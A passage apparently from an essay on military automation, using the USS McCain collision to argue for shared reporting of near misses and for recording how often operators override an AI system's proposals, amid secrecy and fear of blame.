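After the *McCain* collision, the Navy surveyed ships' crews about their navigation systems. The crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens, so in 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles. Ding found no evidence, however, that it would involve users in the redesign. Crews also told investigators that they had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. A system for sharing such reports between ships and with the developer might have revealed the problem before ten sailors died.

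Reports from war alone will accumulate slowly. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that AI depends on many opportunities for training, while wars are rare and unpredictable. A shared record, such as the central one proposed in the Senate bill, would need to include exercises and near misses. It would also need the total number of proposals the robot made, the number operators overrode, and the results of later checks on a sample of those they accepted. Without those checks, a fall in overrides could mean either a better robot or less attentive operators.

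Secrecy limits how widely services can share these reports, and fear of blame may stop people from writing them. After the collision, the Navy dismissed the *McCain*'s top officers. The officials and organizations responsible for the software were not held to account, and the Navy kept working with the same contractor. A sailor who reports a near miss risks punishment, while most of the benefit goes to crews on other ships.
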